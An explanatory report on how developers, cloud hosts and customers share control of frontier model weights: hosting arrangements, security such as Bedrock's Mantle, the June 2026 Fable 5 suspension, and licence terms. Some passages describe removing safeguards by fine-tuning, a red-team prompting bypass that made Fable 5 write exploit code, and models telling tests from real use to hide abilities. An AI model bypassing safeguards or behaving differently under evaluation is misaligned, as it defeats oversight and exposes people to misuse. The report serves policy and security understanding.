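# Who may hold, run and copy frontier model weights: developers, cloud hosts and customers

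## What are model weights, and what does it mean to have access to them?

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what it produces in reply to a given input. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google guard the weights of their best models and sell only access to the models. But cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon and Google.

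Three parties deal with the same weights. The developer trained the model, the host owns or operates the machines that run it, and the customer uses it and supplies the prompts (the questions, documents and instructions that go in). One organisation can be two of these. For example, Google develops its Gemini models and owns data centres that run them, and a laboratory that installs a model on its own supercomputer is both customer and host. Contracts set out what each party may do with the weights, and technical controls enforce some of those terms. How much each party relies on these controls depends on how much it trusts the others.

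### From training to a file

A language model is a network of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, with connections from each layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection. During training, software runs the network on billions or trillions of examples, measuring how wrong its output is and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts from more than 30 countries. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

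A model's weights are stored in a file or a set of files. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta publishes, has about eight billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about sixteen gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The most capable models are far larger, but copying one still costs almost nothing compared with training it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the techniques and design know-how behind a model, unlike its weights, generally do not exist as a single digital object. They are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of them away. Weights are easier to guard because a developer can know where every copy is, but a thief who gets the file has a finished product.

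Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The software converts a prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in each layer, and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. This process leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on narrower data, such as a large collection of radiological images, which produces a new version of the weight file.

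A fourth process, distillation, trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by learning from the teacher's outputs. It does not require the teacher's weights, so anyone who can collect enough of those outputs can try it.

This leaves fairly few jobs that need the file itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets very strict protections for weights, names training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). The standard confines the systems that do these jobs to isolated networks and keeps all other systems outside.

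### Why the weights lie open while the model runs

Encryption protects model weights well while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But inference requires arithmetic on the weights, which can't be done while they are encrypted in the ordinary way, so the serving software must decrypt them first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security specialists, treats this need for decryption as the gap that traditional security leaves open.

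*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how software usually loads the weights into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) when the service starts and leaves them there, readable, until the service stops, which may be after millions of requests. The GPUs need the weights on every pass, and decrypting them each time would slow the work too much. A developer that rents the machines controls the software but not the physical hardware that holds its weights. Confidential computing, which runs software inside hardware-protected areas that the machine's operator should be unable to read, is the main attempt to reduce this exposure.

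Fully homomorphic encryption is an exception in principle, because it lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes encrypting the weights, which would hide the model from the host, from encrypting the queries, which hides the customer's prompts.

Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built a system in which the customer sends one encrypted prompt, goes offline and later collects an encrypted reply, and the server can read neither. But the server holds the weights unencrypted, so the system doesn't protect a developer who distrusts the host.

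It is also very slow. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, a single Nvidia H100 chip needed 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token after that. For Llama 3 8B, Kanpak and Unat project about 26 minutes per token at a short context, counting only the most time-consuming operation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster time for processing the prompt alone, with eight H100s taking 25.3 seconds for 128 tokens on Llama 3 8B. Speeds are improving quickly. On one older model, You and colleagues cut an earlier system's reported time by a factor of 24.5. Even so, generating a reply of a few hundred words with a frontier-size model is still far too slow to be practical, so for now whoever runs such a model has readable weights somewhere in the machines.

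### Why nobody can recall a copy

Suppose a developer learns that a customer is using its model to write malicious software. If the customer reaches the model through an API (application programming interface, which lets programs send requests to a service), the developer can close the account and further requests will fail. If the customer has downloaded the weights, closing the account won't stop them, because they can run the model on their own computers without sending requests to the developer.

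According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the copy, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

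Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a published model, which deters many casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy that someone has stored or reposted. Flaws are also harder to fix once weights are published. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a developer that has published its weights can only release a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

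Someone who runs a private copy of a model can also get around its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that filter the model's inputs and outputs, and the person can leave them off. Others come from training, and further training can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of published text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Techniques that resist tampering can make this harder.

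Published weights are useful because of this same independence from the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable weights: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, and the developer's inability to monitor use or to withdraw access. The first three let a research group adapt a model to a minority language or keep its own sensitive data on site. A developer cannot grant them and keep the power to monitor use and withdraw access. Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the thief has no licence.

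### Eight rights and five arrangements

Access to a model can be partial. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels, from models that no outsider can use to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Their scale covers what outsiders receive and has no separate category for hosts. To describe what a host or a customer has, it helps to divide access into eight rights: to hold a copy of the weights, run the model, change it, distil from it, read its prompts and outputs, inspect the weights, switch the model off, and delete a copy of the weights.

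In practice, anyone who holds a readable copy of a model's weights also has most other forms of access and control, whatever the contract permits. Having one of those other forms does not necessarily bring a copy or the rest. For example, an API customer can distil from a model without holding its weights, and a company that rents out machines can switch a model off by withdrawing the machines, without ever having had permission to run it.

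Five arrangements cover most of the ways people use models today. In the simplest, the developer serves the model from its own machines. In another, it runs the service on rented machines.

A host can also operate the service itself. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares these last two arrangements, because customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models either way. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts, and AWS handles login and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from several developers, AWS runs the models and processes the prompts.

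Installing the weights at the customer's site is rarer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Google Cloud offers Gemini models on hardware in a customer's own data centre, with or without an outside connection. The fifth arrangement is to publish the weights.

The table shows who can ordinarily exercise each right, though a contract may forbid some of these actions. Details vary by product, most of all for installations at a customer's site.

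| Right | Developer's own service | Developer's service on rented machines | Platform operated by the host | Installation at the customer's site | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a copy | Developer | Developer, partly on the host's hardware | Developer and host | Developer and customer | Anyone |
| Run it | Developer | Developer | Host | Customer, or a contractor on site | Anyone with the computers |
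| Change it | Developer | Developer | Developer, through new versions; host, in copies fine-tuned for a customer | Developer, through new versions; customer, if the set-up allows | Anyone |
| Distil from it | Developer; customer, from outputs | Developer; customer, from outputs | Developer; host and customer, from outputs | Developer; customer, from outputs | Anyone |
| Read prompts and outputs | Developer and customer | Developer and customer | Host and customer; developer too for some models | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
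| Inspect the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer; host, if its copy is readable to staff | Developer; customer, if its copy is readable | Anyone |
| Switch it off | Developer | Developer; host, by withdrawing machines | Host | Customer | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Delete a copy | Developer | Developer | Host, for the copy it runs | Customer, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy |

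The largest change between neighbouring columns comes when the host starts running the service. A developer on rented machines can still stop the model, replace it and see how people use it, but on a platform the host operates, it depends on the host for all three. According to Epoch AI, the developer may also be unable to move the computing power behind such a platform to its own research. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies' own platforms used roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025, so Anthropic kept operational control over most of its capacity.

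When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer's use. The customer has changed the model but still does not have a file of its weights. AWS processes prompts and outputs, and the developer normally does not see them. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which AWS may keep this data and share it with the developer, and some models are available only to customers who accept that setting.

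### What "cannot be inspected" means

Discussions of these arrangements often turn on the claim that somebody cannot inspect something, and the phrase covers three separate problems.

One problem is that the developer cannot see inside the host's machines. On Bedrock, AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, which also keeps customers' prompts from the developer, according to AWS's *Data protection*. A developer that rents machines directly can see its own software but little of what lies beneath it. Jain and colleagues point out that the developer cannot audit the infrastructure's operators or the other tenants who share it. Better evidence about the host's hardware and staff could in principle solve this problem of trust between companies.

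Customers of closed models usually submit inputs and receive outputs without access to the weights, according to NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy. To find out whether this month's model is the same as last month's, a customer has to rely on the supplier's word or test the outputs. Gekker and colleagues expect confidential computing to let developers run closed models on other people's hardware while keeping control of the weights. A customer could then have the weights on its own machines but be unable to read them.

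Nobody, including the developer, can yet read from a model's weights how it will behave. Anyone with the file can print every number in it, but no single number shows whether the model will refuse a request or deceive a user, because behaviour arises from billions of weights acting together. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often find it difficult to predict how a model will behave or explain why it acquires new abilities. Testing helps, but it covers only some situations. Bengio and colleagues also found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

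Solving one of these problems may not solve another. A hospital that downloads published weights and runs them on its own servers does not rely on an outside host and can examine every number in the model, but it still cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do with an unusual patient record.

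## How do cloud platforms divide control among developer, host and customer?

Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock buy it from Anthropic, pay Amazon for it, and send their prompts to machines that Amazon alone operates. Google and Microsoft also sell Claude, and Amazon has a second channel. The cloud company runs the model in some of these offers and Anthropic runs it in others, but they look much alike to a buyer because the bill always comes from the cloud company.

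### How a model gets onto Bedrock

An AWS account is an isolated set of computing resources with its own permissions, and an AWS Region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm. In each Region that offers Bedrock, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer whose models it sells on the service. According to AWS's documentation, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts.

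The developer delivers its model to AWS, which makes a "deep copy", a complete duplicate that no longer depends on the original, and puts it in the deployment account. That copy answers customers' prompts. The developer cannot enter the account, so it sees neither the prompts nor Bedrock's logs. AWS describes what it copies as the developer's "inference and training software" and does not mention weights, but the software would be useless without them, so AWS must hold the weights too.

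According to 2024 AWS documentation quoted in an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock's inference account could call the models there, but the escrow account could not access Bedrock. In law, escrow means that a neutral party holds something for two others. AWS has since dropped the word and now says the copy is in an account that belongs to Amazon.

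Amazon probably keeps several copies of a popular model. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese firm that resells Claude, found that AWS could send an American customer's request for Claude Fable 5 to any of three Regions, in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. If each Region has its own deployment account, as AWS describes, each needs its own copy of the weights.

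AWS also chooses the chips, and customers see only the text the model returns. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, quote the head of AWS as saying in November 2025 that Trainium, Amazon's own chip, powered more than half of Bedrock's token usage. Moving a model to Trainium can take longer than setting it up on Nvidia's chips, but they estimate that it takes only days. A developer's weights may therefore run on chips the host designed and software it wrote.

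### What Amazon claims for Mantle

That software is Mantle, Bedrock's inference engine. Customers can reach Bedrock through two web addresses, one with "mantle" in its name, but both lead to Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. Mantle's security design therefore covers every model on the platform.

Anthony Liguori, Mantle's lead engineer, described its design in December 2025 in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Zero operator access means that the host's staff have no technical means of reaching customer data. Cloud companies ordinarily limit which employees can log in to which machines, and they record and audit what those employees do there. Amazon's engineers cannot log in to Mantle's machines because Amazon has not installed the usual tools for opening a remote session (Secure Shell, AWS's own Session Manager, serial consoles)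 anywhere in the system. They administer it through automation and restricted interfaces instead.

Mantle accepts updates to its inference software only if they carry a valid signature. The machines also use attestation, in which a security module signs a measurement of the running software so that other systems can check that it is the approved version.

Liguori concludes that no operator at AWS, at the customer or at the model's developer can access the customer's data, such as prompts and completions. His post mentions weights in only one sentence, which says that signed attestation backs the services that "are responsible for handling model weights" and that run inference. This gives assurance about which software handles the weights, but not that Amazon's staff have no means of obtaining them.

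In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that Mantle launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but gave no detail of how the protection works.

The same measures probably protect weights to some degree, because a technician who cannot log in to a machine cannot copy any file from it that way. But Liguori does not explain where the weights are kept between delivery and loading, who holds the keys that sign new software, or how many people must approve a change. Somebody at Amazon decides which code is approved, and approved code has to read the weights. In its general account of operator access across its cloud, AWS says that sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. That account, too, defines zero operator access in terms of customer data.

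Zero operator access on Bedrock has exceptions, even for prompts. It is now "subject to" abuse detection, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS staff may read prompts sent to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, if AWS's automated filters flag them.

### Who runs Claude on each cloud

Google's arrangement resembles Bedrock. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the part of its customer contract for particular products, lists two "Hosted Services": Bedrock, which Amazon hosts and manages, and Vertex AI, which Google hosts and manages. Google now calls Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as Ontiveros and colleagues note.

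Despite its name, Claude Platform on AWS works the other way round. Anthropic runs it and processes the data "outside the AWS boundary", according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, while AWS calls the product a commercial integration. The customer has to accept AWS's service terms as well as Anthropic's commercial terms, data-processing addendum and usage policy. Anthropic warns that it might run inference outside AWS altogether for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026, so Amazon may not own the machines.

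Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its counterpart to Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the service under both, and the choice changes only whose machines run the model. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that under the Azure option, Microsoft's infrastructure receives the requests and runs the GPUs, while under the Anthropic option the data may leave Azure. Microsoft also states that Anthropic operates the inference, acts as the data processor (the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf) and is responsible for the promised level of service.

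Some European buyers would prefer Microsoft to be the operator. InfoQ (2026) quotes Gregor Beuster, a software engineer, who expects Anthropic's role to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and finds OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get past a company's approval process. A likely reason is that a firm that has already vetted Microsoft must now vet Anthropic as well. InfoQ notes that Anthropic is subject to the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever they store it, but Microsoft is an American company too, so the law can't fully explain the preference.

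| How the customer gets Claude | Who operates the model | Whose machines | Whether Anthropic can stop it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Amazon's | No, it must ask AWS |
| Google's platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Google | Google's | No, it must ask Google |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages, possibly outside AWS | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Yes |
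| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages | Yes |

The last column follows from who operates the model. It does not show what either side has agreed in private.

### What Anthropic promises to customers on other companies' clouds

On Bedrock, Anthropic is the legal seller, although Amazon supplies the computing and distribution. Ontiveros and colleagues, who analyse the finances of data centres, explain that Anthropic books the full revenue from each sale, while Amazon invoices the customer and collects separate payments for computing and distribution. Anthropic gains access to Amazon's customers and to computing capacity without a long, expensive rental contract, but pays more for that capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that at least 80 to 90 per cent of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models. Amazon would therefore put a large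 business at risk if it mishandled Anthropic's weights.

They also say that, in such a deal, a developer should ideally want the cloud company to be able to run the model with little or no access to the weights. AWS's public documents do not establish that Bedrock meets that standard.

The contract divides a Bedrock customer's remedies between Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms and warns that changes to them may materially affect the customer's use of Claude. The customer must follow both companies' policies. It pays Amazon, normally at rates Anthropic sets, and a new rate takes effect within 30 days after either company posts it.

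Anthropic also tells these customers that the technology it supplies gives it no access to their instances on the cloud platforms, including prompts and outputs. A June 2026 version of the terms made no exception to this, but the statement is now subject to a clause on "Covered Models" that allows Anthropic to retain and review prompts for safety.

Anthropic decides which models are covered, and extra policies on retention, review and access apply wherever those models are offered, as AWS (2026) acknowledged when it launched Fable 5.1 in September. The deployment account has technical controls that block Anthropic's access to Bedrock, but Anthropic can require customers to agree to review before using its best models.

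The terms contain nothing about weights because they bind only Anthropic and its customers. Amazon and Google must have agreed separately with Anthropic on any duties to look after their copies of Claude.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

For years, Amazon's cloud offered Claude, Google's offered Claude and its own Gemini, and Microsoft's offered OpenAI's GPT models. In late May 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues reported that AWS had recently gained OpenAI's models and that Microsoft had gained Claude. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* presents the latest GPT and Claude models in one catalogue. AWS later added an option, described in *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, that passes requests only between data centres in India, such as those in Mumbai and Hyderabad, for customers who must keep their data in the country.

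AWS makes no exception for OpenAI in its description of how Bedrock works. If that description holds for OpenAI's closed models, OpenAI delivers them to Amazon, Amazon copies them into accounts that OpenAI cannot enter, and Mantle runs them. Handing closed models to a second large cloud company was a bigger step than OpenAI's earlier release of some open-weight models, which Bedrock also carries but anyone can download.

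Microsoft operates OpenAI's GPT models on Azure as its own products, under a licence that gives it unusually broad rights. It hosts Claude there but does not operate it. On Bedrock, Amazon operates both GPT and Claude.

These deals have given more companies copies of the most valuable models. Customers can now switch clouds without changing models, which makes it harder for each host to keep them. Each new host is also one more company whose staff, software and buildings must protect the developer's weights, and an attacker needs to breach only the least secure host to steal them.

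### Who can withdraw a model

A customer can stop using a model at any time, and an administrator can use AWS's permission system to block particular employees' access to it. The customer cannot keep the model running if someone else ends the service.

AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or fails to answer questions about its use. AWS can also stop a model for all customers, because it controls the accounts in which the copies run.

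Anthropic cannot shut off its models on Bedrock directly. It has to ask Amazon to end the service, and their contract presumably obliges Amazon to agree in some circumstances. On Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic can stop the model itself. The cloud company still controls sign-in and billing there, so it could stop offering the service through its own platform without Anthropic's help.

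Governments can act on any of these companies. In June 2026 the US government issued an order about a model that had been on sale for three days, and the order passed from the developer to the host.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. AWS began selling Fable 5 the same day through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026).

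On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it would have to disable the models for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time.

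Amazon acted on Anthropic's request. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern, about four hours after the directive arrived, AWS posted a notice on its service-status page saying that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models, for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the directive. Anthropic's other models kept working. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice, and Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same statement. AWS also added the statement to its launch post for Fable 5, according to InfoQ.

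Anthropic was closing its own service at about the same time. Willison (2026), in *13th June 2026*, published the log of a script that queried Fable 5 roughly once a minute and got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern, after which the next attempt failed. Anthropic had therefore asked Amazon to act at least half an hour before it finished cutting off its own users.

The two companies' statements do not make clear what happened to the weights. AWS wrote about revoking access, which it could do by refusing customers' requests while keeping the copies in its accounts. Neither company announced that Amazon had deleted any copies. Amazon also had strong reason to comply because a federal order backed the request, so the episode doesn't show what a host would do if it disagreed with the developer.

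Amazon had a second role in these events. Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, but does not say how the report reached the government. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompting method that led it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial model.

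A team at Amazon, the host, produced the finding that led to the order, and Amazon then shut the model down on its own platform, Bedrock. But Amazon and Anthropic both attribute the shutdown to Anthropic's compliance with the order, and neither suggests that Amazon withdrew the model on its own initiative.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

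Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to "re-enable access" on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. AWS controlled that step on Bedrock. Herzog announced that Fable 5 would return there the next day with stronger guardrails, which Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic improve.

Classmethod got a response from the model on Bedrock through Northern Virginia on the afternoon of 1 July, Japan time, some 18 days after Amazon's notice. Three requests through the worldwide routing option still ended in server errors, and the newer of Bedrock's two addresses returned errors in all five Regions tested indicating that the model did not exist.

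## What rights over weights do licences grant?

When Anthropic wanted Fable 5 removed from Bedrock, it had to ask Amazon, because Amazon held the copies in accounts that Anthropic could not enter. A developer that hands over its weights loses physical control of them and relies on a contract instead. The contract usually includes a licence, which permits the other party to use the developer's property in ways it would otherwise have no right to. The force of a licence depends partly on whether the law treats weights as property, which is unclear even though they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

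### Trade secrets, copyright and contract

American law protects different parts of an AI system in different ways. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, copyright covers code that people wrote, patents cover some methods, and trade secrecy covers weights, datasets and prompts.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) warns that an owner who sues must show that it took such measures. A developer that sent its weights to a host without confidentiality terms or security requirements could therefore lose its trade secret claim if the weights leaked.

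If a trade secret claim succeeds, a court can order the other side to stop using the secret and to pay for the developer's losses or hand over its gains. For wilful and malicious theft, it can award up to twice that amount on top. But the law allows reverse engineering and independent invention, and a third party is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Publication also destroys secrecy. After a leak, the developer can still sue the thief but has little hope of pursuing everyone who downloaded the file.

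Copyright would help more after a leak, because it protects published works and binds people who never agreed to a licence. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that it covers weights. They point out that American copyright requires a human author, whereas a training algorithm sets the weights automatically. Even if a court found a human author, copyright does not cover functional things, and weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could argue that its weights are a compilation of the training data, but it usually doesn't own that data, and when authors sue, developers tend to argue that their models rarely store copies of it.

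The requirement for a human author has since become firmer. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, who had sought copyright in a picture his AI system made, according to Garrett Ham Blog. Weights differ from that picture because engineers make many choices about data, algorithms and settings before training starts. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices amount to authorship.

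Registering a copyright could also damage a trade secret. The US Copyright Office makes deposited copies available to the public, as Mondaq explains, so whatever part of the work an applicant deposits stops being secret. The applicant can sometimes submit identifying material instead of the whole work, but some of the work still becomes public.

Weights may be subject to other people's copyright even if the developer holds none in them. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court issued a preliminary ruling in a case against Suno, an AI music generator, brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) cites the ruling as a reason for companies to check the model file itself for infringement before release. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, England's High Court took the opposite view of an image model, declining to treat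 its weights as stored copies of the training pictures, according to ITLawCo. A company that accepts a copy of someone else's weights may therefore take on a legal risk that varies by country.

Contract is the remaining protection, and The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls it the last real line of defence. Its main weakness is that it binds only those who agreed to it. Meta faced this problem in 2023, when the weights of its first Llama model, which it had offered to approved researchers, leaked onto the internet. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but Henderson and Lemley recount that it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

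Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract against someone who signed it. Some American courts hold that federal copyright law overrides a contract term that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the usage restrictions in many open-weight licences are probably unenforceable. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its "responsible use" terms.

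These doubts apply less strongly to a deal such as Anthropic's with Amazon. Two companies with lawyers negotiated it, the weights are still secret, and federal trade secret law applies alongside the contract. The developer is more likely to have trouble detecting a breach than proving that the contract is binding.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has much broader rights over another company's frontier models than Amazon does. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies have renegotiated their agreement several times since. They published summaries of two recent versions, in October 2025 and April 2026, but not the agreements themselves.

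Under the October version, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to "research IP" (intellectual property), which OpenAI (2025) defined as the confidential methods used to develop models, run through 2030. They end earlier if a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and the announcement gave no more precise definition.

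OpenAI's announcement excludes model architecture, weights, and the code for inference and fine-tuning from research IP. This exclusion favours Microsoft, because the earlier deadline for research IP does not apply to those items. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights", and The Decoder reads the clause in the same way.

Microsoft's rights are least clear for models that OpenAI builds only for internal use or research, because the announcement counts them as research IP. The most likely reading is that Microsoft's rights to unreleased models end when its rights to research methods end, while its rights to the weights of released models last through 2032. The published wording does not settle this. It is also unclear whether Microsoft receives a file of the weights for every model or only the right to use the model.

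Microsoft may also use OpenAI's technology to build its own. If it used that technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the October terms would cap the computing power used for the resulting models, at a level well above what developers used for the leading models of the time. The terms also left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Letting a licensee build on its technology is a far greater concession for a developer than letting a host serve its model, because the licensee can learn from the weights and then compete.

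The licence also restricted OpenAI. It was exclusive until April 2026, so OpenAI could not give other companies the same rights. The October 2025 announcement listed as a new provision that OpenAI could release open-weight models meeting certain capability criteria. Evidently OpenAI had needed Microsoft's agreement to publish weights it had trained itself.

OpenAI later announced new investors and partners, and OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the October terms still stood. The two companies amended those terms on 27 April 2026, and both published the same five-point list describing the amendment (OpenAI, 2026).

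| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licensed to Microsoft through 2032 | Licensed to Microsoft through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Research methods | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
| Sales through other clouds | API products only on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | All products on any cloud, though Azure normally gets them first |
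| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verifies AGI | Microsoft stops paying OpenAI; OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap |
| Copies of weights after the licence ends | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Non-exclusive" means that OpenAI can grant comparable rights to other cloud providers and technology partners without breaching its agreement, as PPC Land explains. OpenAI's models were available on Amazon Bedrock by late May. Microsoft kept its own rights under the amendment, so in practice the change has let OpenAI add licensees.

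Nothing in the April list replaces the October terms on research methods, the expert panel or the computing cap, so those terms may survive or the companies may have dropped them. The new payments run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which suggests that the partners wanted to reduce how much depended on a declaration of AGI, at least financially.

Much of the information an outsider would need to judge the licence is still private. The companies have not published what security Microsoft must maintain around the weights, which of its staff can access them, or what counts as the "appropriate safety guardrails" that the October terms attached to models built after AGI. More could become public if OpenAI sells shares to the public, because American companies that do so normally have to file their most important contracts, with sensitive passages removed. OpenAI submitted a draft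 prospectus in June 2026, but did so confidentially, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A listing is unlikely before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

Companies that hold copies of model weights can have different rights over them. Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its own products and, within limits, use them to develop new ones. Amazon makes a complete copy of Claude and serves it to customers, but *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a comparison of the two companies' partnerships by the law firm BCLP, found that Anthropic had not granted Amazon rights comparable to Microsoft's. It described Bedrock as a channel for distributing Claude.

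### Apple's access to Gemini

Google has reportedly let Apple hold and distil Gemini. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and other Apple features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The new models would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own system for processing users' requests in data centres.

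In March, The Information reported that Apple's Gemini deal went further than outsiders had known. Citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, it said Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models, some small enough for a phone. The outlet had reported earlier that Apple could also fine-tune a version of Gemini. Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple, found the level of access unsurprising, since Apple at least had the right to run Gemini-based models in its own facilities.

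Apple described the finished models in June without naming Gemini. It said it had "custom-built" a family of five models "in collaboration with Google". Two, with 3 billion and 20 billion weights, run on Apple's devices, and three run on servers. All five began from "a common initial foundation" and then specialised. Apple did not say who trained that foundation or what it was.

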